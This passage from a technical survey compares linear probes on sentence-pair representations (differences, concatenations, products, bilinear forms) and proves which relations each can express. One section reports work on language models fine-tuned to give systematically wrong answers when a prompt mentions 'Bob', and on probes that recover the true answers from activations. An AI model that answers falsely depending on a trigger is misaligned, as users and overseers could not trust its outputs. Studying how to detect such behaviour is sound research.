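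An intercept $b$ turns the rule into $f(s_2)-f(s_1)>t$ with threshold $t=-b$. If $t\ge 0$, the predicted relation is still asymmetric and transitive. It is asymmetric because a difference above $t$ in one order means a difference below $-t$ in the other, and transitive because two differences above $t$ sum to more than $2t$, which is at least $t$. However, a positive threshold leaves some pairs unrelated in both orders. For example, if $t=1$ and $f$ is 1 for tea, 1.8 for soup and 2.6 for coffee, the probe predicts that the coffee is hotter than the tea but doesn't rank the soup against either.

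A negative threshold makes every sentence related to itself. With $t=-1$, the relation also holds in both orders for any two sentences less than one unit apart. It is not transitive, because it holds from coffee to soup and from soup to tea, where the differences are −0.8, but not from coffee to tea, where the difference is −1.6. Every pair is related in at least one order, because one of the two differences is at least zero and so above the threshold.

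If the task is to predict direction, the intercept therefore only adds a preference for one slot. Kirin found a severe case of this preference in a larger, non-linear evaluator of reply pairs. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply was always in the first slot and 19.2% when the replies were swapped. For 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first, regardless of order. Averaging over the two orders removes the slot preference, and doing so gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

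The simplest remedy for a linear probe is to leave out the intercept $b$. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on every difference twice, as $+\Delta$ with label 1 and as $-\Delta$ with label 0. This has the same effect because the loss on this mirrored dataset is the same for $b$ and $-b$ and is lowest at $b=0$.

### Why symmetric relations are out of reach

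Suppose a relation is symmetric and the test contains both orders of every pair. A related pair then needs a positive prediction both ways round:

$$f(s_2)-f(s_1)>t \quad\text{and}\quad f(s_1)-f(s_2)>t$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0>2t$, so $t$ must be negative. For an unrelated pair, both differences must score at most $t$, and adding those inequalities gives $0\le 2t$, so $t$ can't be negative. No threshold satisfies both conditions. A difference probe will therefore make a mistake on any test that contains at least one related and one unrelated pair, whatever the probe's weights and however well the model represents meaning. This means the probe can't express paraphrase or contradiction.

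A linear classifier on differences also cannot express entailment. Two paraphrases entail each other, which requires $t<0$, but if two sentences are unrelated, neither entails the other, which requires $t\ge 0$.

A linear probe on difference vectors can't exceed 75% accuracy on a test that presents equal numbers of paraphrase and unrelated pairs in both orders. With a negative threshold, the probe could get every paraphrase pair right in both orders if paraphrases always lie close together on its scale, but it would get every unrelated pair wrong in at least one order. With a non-negative threshold, it gets every paraphrase pair wrong in at least one order.

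Logistic regression won't get that far. If the training data contain both orders of each pair with the same label, replacing $w$ by $-w$ merely exchanges the two orders and leaves the loss $L$ unchanged. The loss is also convex, meaning that its value halfway between two weight vectors is at most the average of its values at the two. Zero is halfway between $w$ and $-w$, so

$$L(0,b)\;\le\;\tfrac12\big[L(w,b)+L(-w,b)\big]\;=\;L(w,b)$$

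No weights do better than all zeros, and if other weights do equally well, the penalty on large weights selects zero. The trained probe therefore gives every pair the same probability, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%.

A difference probe that does well on paraphrases has therefore probably learned something about how the researcher arranged the pairs. For instance, a program might have written the second sentence of every paraphrase pair, while people wrote both sentences of every unrelated pair. The probe could then separate the two classes by comparing how machine-written the two sentences are, but this would stop working if someone swapped the sentences in each pair.

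### Direction is not relatedness

Asymmetric relations pose a different problem. A scale of generality for words ranks "animal" above "dog", correctly, since dogs are animals, but it also ranks "plant" above "dog". A probe that has learned this scale can determine which word in a pair is more general, but not whether its category includes the other.

A linear classifier could accurately predict which of two words is broader using a scale unrelated to categories, such as word frequency. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset for grading how strongly one word is a type of another, includes a baseline that calls the more frequent word the broader one. Frequency turned out to be a strong indicator of which word is broader. Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency?*, recommend checking every method that predicts the broader word for this bias.

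The limit can be made precise. For any four sentences,

$$[f(B)-f(A)] + [f(D)-f(C)] \;=\; [f(D)-f(A)] + [f(B)-f(C)]$$

A linear probe on difference vectors gives each sentence X a score $s(X)$ and predicts that X entails Y when $s(X) - s(Y)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Let A be "Ann bought a red bicycle", B "Ann bought a bicycle", C "The kettle is boiling" and D "The kettle is hot". The scores satisfy $(s(A) - s(B)) + (s(C) - s(D)) = (s(A) - s(D)) + (s(C) - s(B))$. If both differences on the left exceed $t$, their sum exceeds $2t$, so at least one difference on the right must exceed $t$ too. A probe that predicts that A entails B and C entails D must therefore also predict that A entails D or that C entails B. Both of those predictions are false, so the probe can classify at most three of the four pairs correctly. Concatenating the sentence vectors doesn't help, because a linear score on the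 concatenated vector is also a sum of one term per sentence.

*Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) describes how a linear classifier on concatenated word vectors wrongly labels "animal" as a category of "sofa" because "animal" looks like a category word. A classifier on differences makes the same mistake. The paper interprets the learned weights as a detector for features typical of category words. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) cites this among the reasons to doubt that such classifiers learn relations at all.

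The negative examples determine whether a test reveals the flaw. If they are reversed pairs, such as "animal" as a type of "dog", the task is to detect direction, which a difference probe can do perfectly. If the researcher makes them by swapping second members between true pairs, the four-sentence equation applies to every swap. Negatives drawn from other relations give different results. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), which tested untrained measures rather than probes, compared category pairs with every other relation in its datasets, first all together and then one at a time. No single measure was best throughout.

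### Several relations at once

A probe that chooses among several relations has a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each relation $r$. Given a difference vector $d$, it predicts the relation with the highest score $w_r\cdot d+b_r$. Each weight vector orders the sentences on its own scale, so the probe isn't restricted to a single ordering.

A linear classifier on difference vectors works well if each relation has its own typical offset. For example, if the difference vectors for "hotter than" cluster around $(2,0)$ and those for "louder than" around $(0,2)$, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ separate them. If the differences in each cluster are normally distributed with the same spread and orientation, the best possible classifier is linear. The classifier works badly if two relations share an offset. "Bigger than" and "heavier than" might be hard to distinguish, since bigger things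 are usually heavier.

A linear classifier can't isolate a class of unrelated pairs, whose differences have no typical offset and can fall anywhere, including among the differences of related pairs. If one label has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score halfway between them, because each linear score at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. Suppose the typical offset for "hotter than" is $\mu$, and two unrelated pairs have differences near 0 and $2\mu$. A probe that labels both correctly will also label a difference near $\mu$ as unrelated, and so miss a typical "hotter than" pair.

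Extra classes let a linear probe express some symmetric relations. Suppose the labels are "hotter", "cooler" and "about as hot", with scores $w\cdot d - t$, $-w\cdot d - t$ and 0 for some positive $t$. The probe predicts "about as hot" whenever $w\cdot d$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, and this prediction is symmetric. This works because the researcher has split the pairs that are not equally hot into two classes, one on each side. To do the same for paraphrase, the researcher would have to split the unrelated pairs into classes by the direction in which they differ, and there are thousands of directions. Two sentences can also be close on a scale but have nothing else in common, such as one about tepid soup and one about a lukewarm bath.

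### When one ordering is not enough

A single scale may not fit a model's judgements, even for a relation that sounds like a simple ranking, such as "funnier than" or "has more inhabitants than". In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between the two items in every pair from a list of 50. Depending on the list, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger US city or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt.

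If all choices come from one scale plus random noise, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: when a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the observed choices fell short of this condition, and compared that with the shortfall in choices simulated from a one-scale model fitted to the same data. The observed shortfall was larger for every model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

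Their explanation is that a model holds several orderings, each consistent in itself, and follows one or another on different occasions. Three orderings are enough to produce a cycle. If a model follows A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a frequency of 67%. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models,

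$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that follow ordering $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the position of item $i$ in that ordering and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin-flip answer. With up to five orderings, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

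Some of the extra orderings look like confusion about particular facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ordering, but third in two others that together made up 41% of its choices. The mixture also doesn't explain every violation of the one-scale condition. Two Gemma models violated it on cities and half-lives, yet the fitted mixture used only one ordering for each model in those cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings, and that nobody has yet validated the orderings independently.

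The study measured answers to prompts that showed both items, so it isn't direct evidence about directions in activation space, but it matters for difference probes trained on a model's own choices. Such a probe must get at least one majority choice wrong in every cycle of three, which lowers its accuracy regardless of how well the activations encode information.

The direction a linear probe finds may also be a blend of several orderings. In the human answers to the car dilemmas, which Chawla and colleagues analysed in the same way, the main ordering had a share of 59% and protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. If the activations encoded these two orderings along roughly opposite directions, a single probe would recover the majority's direction with smaller weights and no sign of the minority ordering. A fairer test would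 fit several weight vectors to repeated choices, $P=\sum_k\pi_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot d)$, and check whether they predict held-out pairs better than a single vector does.

Kirin ran a related test on activations, using human preferences between replies. One small neural network scored each reply separately and subtracted the scores, so it had to place all replies in a conversation on a single scale. Another received both replies at once and could represent cyclic preferences. The first picked the preferred reply in 64.9% of pairs and the second in 65.6%. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Kirin counts this result as unresolved under a rule fixed in advance. The single scale therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all. But the dataset has only one pair of replies per conversation, and a cycle requires at least three replies, so the test could hardly have detected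 one.

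## Difference compared with concatenation

### Tied weights

Instead of subtracting one sentence representation from the other, a researcher can place the two end to end and train separate weights for each half. The resulting concatenation probe computes

$$s(h_1,h_2) = w_1\cdot h_1 + w_2\cdot h_2 + b$$

Setting $w_1=-w$ and $w_2=w$ turns this into $w\cdot(h_2-h_1)+b$, so every difference probe is a concatenation probe whose halves have opposite weights. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, pointed this out for a classifier of entailment and contradiction:

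$$W(h_1-h_2) = [\,W,\;-W\,]\,[h_1;h_2]$$

A linear probe on the difference $h_1 - h_2$ is equivalent to a linear probe on the concatenated vector $[h_1;h_2]$ whose weights on $h_2$ are the negatives of its weights on $h_1$. A difference probe therefore can't express anything that a concatenation probe can't, and without a penalty on large weights the concatenation probe always fits the training pairs at least as well. If the difference probe scores higher on new pairs, the reason must be that it has fewer weights to estimate or that tying the weights blocked a misleading cue. The higher score isn't evidence that the model stores the relation as a difference.

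For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the difference probe has 4,097 parameters and the concatenation probe has 8,193. The extra ones cost accuracy even if the data contain no misleading cues. Suppose the two orientations of a pair lie two standard deviations apart along one direction of the difference vector, and all other directions contain only independent noise. Take a very simple classifier whose weight vector is the average training input, with the sign reversed for negative examples. With $p$ inputs and $n$ training pairs, its accuracy on new pairs is roughly

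$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+p/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Concatenation adds 4,096 directions of pure noise, which doubles $p$.

| Training pairs | Difference | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 77% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 83% | 82% |

With unlimited data, the difference and the concatenation both reach 84%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the gap in an actual experiment could be larger or smaller.

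The penalty on large weights can also distort the comparison. A concatenation probe with weights $(-w, w)$ has a penalty of $2\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, twice the $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ penalty for the equivalent difference probe. A fair test therefore has to tune $\alpha$ separately for each probe.

### What the sum adds

The score of a concatenation probe can be rewritten in terms of the difference and the sum of the two representations:

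$$w_1\cdot h_1 + w_2\cdot h_2 \;=\; \frac{w_2-w_1}{2}\cdot(h_2-h_1) \;+\; \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\cdot(h_1+h_2)$$

Subtraction discards the sum of the two vectors, which is twice their average. In the toy example, the sum is $(8,4,1)$ for the two kettle sentences and $(-4,4,1)$ for the two soup sentences, so it clearly shows the topic. It also contains the absolute level of heat, which is the same for both pairs.

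Some relations, such as "costs more than twice as much as", depend on absolute values as well as the difference between them. Suppose a model encodes price along one direction. Tickets at £10 and £25 meet the condition with a difference of 15, while tickets at £100 and £120 fail it with a difference of 20. No minimum difference accepts the first pair and rejects the second, because the relation requires a larger difference at higher prices. A concatenation probe with weights −2 and 1 classifies both pairs correctly, with scores of 5 and −80. However, if the model encodes the logarithm of the price, the condition for prices $a$ and $b$ becomes $\log b - \log a > \log 2$, and a difference probe is enough. A concatenation probe's advantage may therefore reflect only the scale on which the model encodes a quantity.

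The two sentences may also need different weights because they play different roles. If they stand in one prompt, only the second vector can contain the result of comparing them. Suppose this result shifts one coordinate of $h_2$ and leaves $h_1$ alone, and the noise in that coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ in each vector and correlation $\rho$ between them. Subtracting $c$ times the first vector leaves noise with variance

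$$\sigma^2(1+c^2-2c\rho)$$

which is lowest at $c=\rho$. A concatenation probe can learn this value, whereas a difference probe always has $c=1$. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, subtracting the whole first vector is worse than ignoring it.

But the sum can also provide a shortcut. If most related pairs come from cookery sites and most unrelated pairs from news articles, a concatenation probe can use the topic to predict the label. Subtraction removes most of this cue, because both sentences in a pair share it.

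Subtraction gives much weaker protection against cues in only one of the sentences. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses a known example from an entailment dataset, where words such as "not" or "nobody" in the second sentence are a cue for contradiction. A concatenation probe can use this cue by setting $w_1$ to zero. A difference probe can use it too, unless the first sentence contains a similar word, because subtracting the first sentence only adds some noise to the cue. A difference probe therefore needs a one-sided baseline as much as a concatenation probe does.

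The penalty can make a concatenation probe favour the sum over the difference, even though it applies equally to weights on both. By the variance formula for matched pairs, noise has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ in the difference and $2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$ in the sum, so at $\rho=0.9$ the sum has 19 times the variance. The sum therefore needs smaller weights to change the score by the same amount, and so incurs a smaller penalty. As a result, a weak correlation between topic and label can have a surprisingly large influence on a concatenation probe, particularly when the sentences are well matched. Rescaling the coordinates of $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't help, since it leaves $\rho$ unchanged. To avoid the problem, the researcher can compute the difference and the sum explicitly and rescale each before training.

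### Pairs shown in both orders

With suitable training data, a concatenation probe becomes a difference probe without any added constraint. Suppose the task is to say which of two sentences describes the hotter thing, and every pair appears in both orders with opposite labels. Let $J(w_1,w_2,b)$ be the average logistic loss plus the penalty $\alpha(\lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2)$.

The swapped copy of a pair has the score $w_1\cdot h_2+w_2\cdot h_1+b$ and the opposite label. In logistic regression, reversing the label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of the score. The swapped copy's loss is therefore the loss that the original would have with weights $-w_2$ and $-w_1$ and intercept $-b$. Since the dataset contains both copies of every pair, and the penalty is unchanged too,

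$$J(w_1,w_2,b) = J(-w_2,-w_1,-b)$$

By the same convexity argument as for symmetric relations, the point halfway between these two settings does at least as well:

$$J\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{2},\;\frac{w_2-w_1}{2},\;0\right)\;\le\; J(w_1,w_2,b)$$

The halfway point has opposite weights on the two halves and no intercept. Moving there also lowers the penalty by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w_1+w_2\rVert^2$, so a setting with $w_1\ne -w_2$ can't be the minimum. A setting with $w_1=-w_2$ and a non-zero intercept can't be the minimum either, because the logistic loss is strictly convex in the score and the halfway point would have a lower loss. The trained probe is therefore a difference probe without an intercept, and it makes the same predictions as one trained on the differences with a penalty of $2\alpha$.

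Choosing the order of each pair at random achieves this only approximately. In a finite sample, the sum will correlate with the label by chance, and a concatenation probe will fit some of that correlation. Including both orders of each pair removes the correlation without extra labelling, but both copies must then stay on the same side of the train-test split. The 84.5% accuracy that Kirin withdrew came from a difference probe whose test set contained exact negatives of training examples.

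A researcher can also remove the sum after training. Kirin splits the score of a pair into a content part, which changes sign when the two members swap places, and an order part, which does not:

$$\tfrac12\big[s(a,b)-s(b,a)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\big[s(a,b)+s(b,a)\big]$$

For a concatenation probe, the content part is the difference term in the earlier rewriting, and the order part is the sum term plus $b$. Scoring each pair in both orders and keeping only the content part therefore turns any concatenation probe into a difference probe, though its weights were learned with the sum available. In Kirin's non-linear evaluator of chatbot replies, the order part was on average 1.5 times the size of the content part.

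If both orders of a pair have the same label, as for paraphrases, the same argument gives $w_1=w_2$, so the concatenation probe uses only the sum of the two sentence vectors. This gives it slightly more information than a difference probe, whose weights are reduced to zero by the symmetry of the labels. However, the sum reflects only the average of the two sentences. It can show that a pair is about cooking, but not whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

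### What neither input can express

The four-sentence argument about entailment applies to concatenation probes too, since their scores also add up one term per sentence. Its simplest case involves only two sentences, $a$ and $b$:

$$s(a,a)+s(b,b) = s(a,b)+s(b,a)$$

The two identical pairs can't both score above a threshold that neither mixed pair exceeds, so a probe for whether two sentences are the same gets at least one of the four pairs wrong. The argument also holds if $a$ and $b$ stand for topics or moods instead of whole sentences, so a linear probe can't detect whether two sentences agree on a feature, even if the model encodes that feature perfectly.

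On one common type of dataset, logistic regression learns nothing at all. Suppose the researcher makes negative examples by shuffling the second members of the related pairs, so that every sentence occurs equally often in both classes and in the same slot. With all weights at zero, the probe gives each pair a probability of one half, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{unrelated}} [h_1;h_2] \;-\; \sum_{\text{related}} [h_1;h_2] \;=\; 0$$

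The two sums are equal because they contain the same vectors in a different arrangement. Since the loss is convex, a zero gradient means zero weights are optimal, and they also minimise the penalty. The probe's accuracy is then 50%. The same proof works for differences. If a linear probe beats chance on shuffled pairs, some sentences must occur more often in one class than in the other.

This limit applies only to linear classifiers, because a classifier with a hidden layer can combine features of the two sentences before computing a score. Papers sometimes describe both kinds as working on "concatenated" vectors.

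### Experiments

Mou and colleagues trained a network on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has 550,000 training pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The network encodes each sentence separately as a vector of 300 numbers, combines the two vectors and passes the result to a softmax layer, a linear classifier for several labels. They varied only how the network combined the vectors. In the results below, "product" means the two vectors multiplied entry by entry.

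| Input to the classifier | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Difference | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Concatenation | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Concatenation and product | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Concatenation and difference | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| All three | 82.4% | 82.1% |

Difference and concatenation scored the same on the test set. With so many training pairs and such short vectors, halving the number of weights should have little effect. Tying the weights also seems to have hurt performance little, although concatenation was 0.9 points ahead on the validation set.

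Adding the difference to the concatenation raised test accuracy by 2.3 points, even though it doesn't let the classifier express anything new. The test set has 10,000 pairs, so the gain is too large to be sampling noise. Mou and colleagues attribute it to optimisation, and some algebra shows how that could work. A classifier that receives $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$ can spread a difference term over all three inputs. This cuts the L2 penalty on that term to a third, from $2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to $\tfrac23\lVert w\rVert^2$, and makes gradient descent learn it three times as fast. The penalty and learning speed for the sum $h_1+h_2$ stay the same. The redundant input therefore biases the classifier towards differences but still lets it use other information in the two vectors.

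This experiment is only indirect evidence about probes, because Mou and colleagues trained the encoder together with the classifier. The encoder could learn to produce vectors that suited each way of combining them, which a frozen language model can't do.

Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, used frozen encoders from four systems that translate English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese or German. They encoded each sentence separately and trained a linear classifier on the two concatenated vectors. They compared this with a richer input that also included the vectors' absolute difference and product. On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset with texts from several genres, concatenation did better with all four encoders, averaging 46.6% accuracy against 42.5% for the richer input. Always guessing the most common label gives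 35.6%. On FN+, which tests whether replacing a word with a possible paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning, the richer input averaged 58.0% and concatenation 55.5%, slightly below the 57.5% from always guessing the most common label.

These numbers are weak evidence about the inputs, because the richer version also built its sentence vectors differently and used a classifier with a hidden layer. It still received both sentence vectors, so missing inputs alone can't explain its worse result on MultiNLI. Either its way of building the vectors lost information or its larger classifier generalised worse. Concatenation's poor result on FN+ is consistent with the additive limit's expected effect on paraphrases, but the richer input barely beat guessing either. Poliak and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which a classifier given only the second sentence beat their results on both datasets.

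Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it mentions "Bob". They then tested whether probes could recover the correct answer from the activations on prompts that mention "Bob". One probe was a logistic regression on the last token of a single prompt. Another used a contrast pair, two copies of the prompt with a different possible answer appended to each, and took the concatenated activations at the answer tokens as input.

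They trained both probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, 0.53, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. The concatenated pairs recovered 75% of this gap and the single prompts 68%, a difference of only about 0.02 in AUROC. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the pairs recovered 89% and the single prompts 81%. On hard multiplication questions, concatenation recovered 88% of the gap and single prompts 73%, but single prompts did slightly better on subtraction and school science.

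The two probes use activations from different tokens, so the gain may come from the appended answer rather than from having two vectors. Mallen and colleagues also urge caution because the fine-tuning didn't cover activations at the answer token. They didn't train a supervised difference probe, so the effect of tying the weights is untested.

Concatenation is still worth trying with contrast pairs, because by the end of the question the model may already represent whether the claim is true. The activations for both prompts would then contain this feature equally, and subtraction would remove it. The difference would keep only features that depend on the appended answer, such as whether that answer is correct. Mallen and colleagues concatenate the activations, following Burns and colleagues, while Maiya and colleagues and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised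 Elicitation* (2026) use the difference.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a difference probe and a concatenation probe on the same activations of a frozen language model and reported both scores. The closest is in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tried to detect whether a model had seen a Wikipedia passage during its original training by comparing its activations on prompts with and without the passage. Probes on the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.900 for a Qwen model, 0.992 for Mistral and 0.934 for Llama. The paper labels the input "concat/diff" and gives one score per model, so the results for concatenation and difference can't be separated.

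Yu and colleagues also compressed the differences at each layer to eight numbers and combined the layers. The resulting probes scored 0.983, 0.934 and 0.950, higher than the first set of probes for two models and lower for the third. With samples of only 50 passages, these gaps are weak evidence for either input. The label is also a property of one passage, so even a clean comparison would provide little evidence about relations between sentences.

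McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, trained probes on Llama 3 activations to rank stories by how closely they parallel a given story. They combined a standard set of comparison features built from the two vectors, so the score doesn't show which feature helped. Logistic regression scored 0.347, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and cosine similarity alone scored 0.324, so all the features together added little.

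Without a direct comparison, the choice has to rest mostly on the algebra and on how the researcher built the dataset.

| Situation | Better input | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to say which way an asymmetric relation runs, and the order of each pair is random | Difference | The sum carries no signal, so its weights only fit noise |
| There are few labelled pairs for the length of the vectors | Difference | It has half as many weights to estimate |
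| Related and unrelated pairs differ in topic or source | Difference | Most of what both sentences share cancels |
| The condition depends on absolute level, as in "more than twice the price" | Concatenation | The threshold on the difference can vary with the sum |
| Both sentences stand in one prompt | Concatenation | The result of the comparison may be in the second vector only |
| The inputs are labelled contrast pairs | Concatenation, with the difference as a check | The model may represent the answer before the prompts diverge |
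| The task is to recognise paraphrases, or to tell true pairs from shuffled ones | Neither | Both scores add up one term per sentence |

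## Absolute differences, products and bilinear probes

Difference and concatenation probes can't recognise paraphrases because their scores are sums of one term per sentence. The usual remedy is to combine the two vectors non-linearly and feed the result to a linear classifier. The absolute difference $|h_1-h_2|$ takes the absolute value of each entry of the difference vector. The elementwise product $h_1\odot h_2$ multiplies each entry of one vector by the corresponding entry of the other. A bilinear form $h_1^\top W h_2$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and learns a weight for each product.

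### Same or different

Suppose one coordinate is +1 if a sentence is about food and −1 if it isn't, and the probe has to predict whether two sentences have the same value.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Difference | Absolute difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +2 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The difference is 0 for matching pairs and either positive or negative for mismatched pairs, so no single threshold on it separates the two groups. A threshold of 1 on the absolute difference separates them, as does a threshold of 0 on the product.

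Neither the absolute difference nor the product changes when the sentences swap places. A probe on either can therefore express symmetric relations but not directional ones. For example, it could detect that two reported temperatures are far apart, but not which sentence reports the higher one.

The product also depends on where zero lies. If the coordinate is 1 for food and 0 for everything else, the product is 1 for two food sentences and 0 for all other pairs, including pairs in which neither sentence is about food. The researcher can fix this by centring the vectors or by including $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the input. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are included, the probe can compute $1-a-b+2ab$ from the two sentences' coordinates $a$ and $b$, which is 1 for every match and 0 for every mismatch. The absolute difference doesn't have this problem, because a constant added to both vectors cancels in the subtraction.

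A more serious problem for a frozen model is that absolute differences and products work entry by entry, whereas features may lie along directions that involve many entries. Suppose $f$ is +1 or −1 for food, $g$ is +1 or −1 for past tense, and the model stores them as $h=(f+g,\;f-g)$. The two entries of the product are

$$f_1f_2+g_1g_2+(f_1g_2+g_1f_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_1f_2+g_1g_2-(f_1g_2+g_1f_2)$$

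Any weighted sum of the products gives agreement on food, $f_1f_2$, the same weight as agreement on tense, $g_1g_2$, so it can't isolate either one. The absolute difference can't separate the two features either, since it is $(2,2)$ whether a pair differs only in food or only in tense. Yet an ordinary linear probe can recover the food feature from a sentence's vector by adding its two entries. A low score on absolute differences or products may therefore mean only that the features aren't aligned with the coordinates.

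### Bilinear forms

A bilinear probe solves this problem because it can multiply any direction in one vector by any direction in the other. In the example, setting all four entries of $W$ to ¼ gives exactly $f_1f_2$.

It can also represent order. Any matrix $W$ is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$W = \tfrac12(W+W^\top) + \tfrac12(W-W^\top)$$

Swapping the sentences changes the sign of the antisymmetric part's contribution to the score but not the symmetric part's. The antisymmetric part can also represent cyclic relations. If rock, paper and scissors are three points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, the score $x_1y_2-y_1x_2$ is positive for each counterclockwise step from one point to the next, so one probe can get all three match-ups right.

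A bilinear form alone has no terms for single sentences. Appending a constant 1 to each vector adds them, which gives the probe everything a concatenation probe has:

$$h_1^\top W h_2 + w_1\cdot h_1 + w_2\cdot h_2 + b$$

If the activations have a non-zero average $c$, a bilinear probe's score still includes terms that depend on only one sentence, such as $c^\top W h_2$. A bilinear probe therefore needs a one-sided baseline too.

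A bilinear probe can't compute the distance between two vectors exactly. The squared distance is $\lVert h_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_2\rVert^2-2\,h_1\cdot h_2$, and the probe can express only the last term. Scaling all vectors to the same length makes the other two terms constant.

The main drawback is the number of weights. Restricting $W$ to rank $k$ reduces it, because the score becomes a sum of $k$ products, $\sum_{j=1}^{k}(l_j\cdot h_1)(r_j\cdot h_2)$, each of which compares one direction in the first vector with one in the second. For a model of width 4,096, the counts including an intercept are:

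| Input | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Difference, absolute difference or product | 4,097 |
| Concatenation | 8,193 |
| Concatenation and absolute difference | 12,289 |
| Concatenation, absolute difference and product | 16,385 |
| Bilinear form of rank 10 | 81,921 |
| Unrestricted bilinear form | 16,777,217 |

### Comparisons of inputs

The best-known comparison is in *Sentence-BERT* by Reimers and Gurevych (2019), which trains the language model BERT to produce sentence vectors. They ran each sentence in a pair through the model separately, averaged its token vectors and gave a linear classifier some combination of the two averages. They trained on about a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI.

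They then discarded the classifier and tested the sentence vectors on a different dataset, in which people had rated the similarity of pairs of sentences. The scores below are rank correlations between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the vectors, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten training runs.

| Input to the classifier during training | Score |
|---|---|
| $h_1, h_2$ | 66.04 |
| $\lvert h_1-h_2\rvert$ | 69.78 |
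| $h_1\odot h_2$ | 70.54 |
| $\lvert h_1-h_2\rvert,\; h_1\odot h_2$ | 78.37 |
| $h_1, h_2,\; h_1\odot h_2$ | 77.44 |
| $h_1, h_2,\; \lvert h_1-h_2\rvert$ | 80.78 |
| $h_1, h_2,\; \lvert h_1-h_2\rvert,\; h_1\odot h_2$ | 80.44 |

Adding the absolute difference to the concatenation raised the score by 14.7 points, and adding the product raised it by 11.4. Adding the product after the absolute difference gave no further gain. Reimers and Gurevych call the absolute difference the most important component, and explain that it brings the vectors of similar sentences closer together during training.

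Like the experiment by Mou and colleagues, this one doesn't test frozen activations, because the encoder was trained anew with each input. The scores measure how well an encoder trained with each input places similar sentences close together, rather than how well each input recovers a relation from existing vectors. The comparison also leaves out the signed difference $h_2-h_1$.

In *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) measured accuracy at predicting the relation itself. Their classifier received the concatenation, absolute difference and product of the two sentence vectors. Removing the difference and product lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 73.5% to 69.7% on genres seen in training, and from 73.6% to 69.2% on new genres. The classifier had two hidden layers, so it could have learned to compare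 the sentences from the concatenation alone, but it evidently did so less well. Here too, the encoder was trained together with the classifier.

*Pairwise Multi-Class Document Classification for Semantic Relations between Wikipedia Articles* (Ostendorff, Ruas and colleagues, 2020) reported much smaller gains with fixed vectors. The task was to decide which of nine relations, if any, held between two Wikipedia articles. One such relation was country of citizenship, which links a person to a country. The classifier again had two hidden layers. The scores are F1.

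| Document vectors | Concatenation | With absolute difference | With absolute difference and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors (fixed) | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.875 |
| Doc2vec (fixed) | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.845 |
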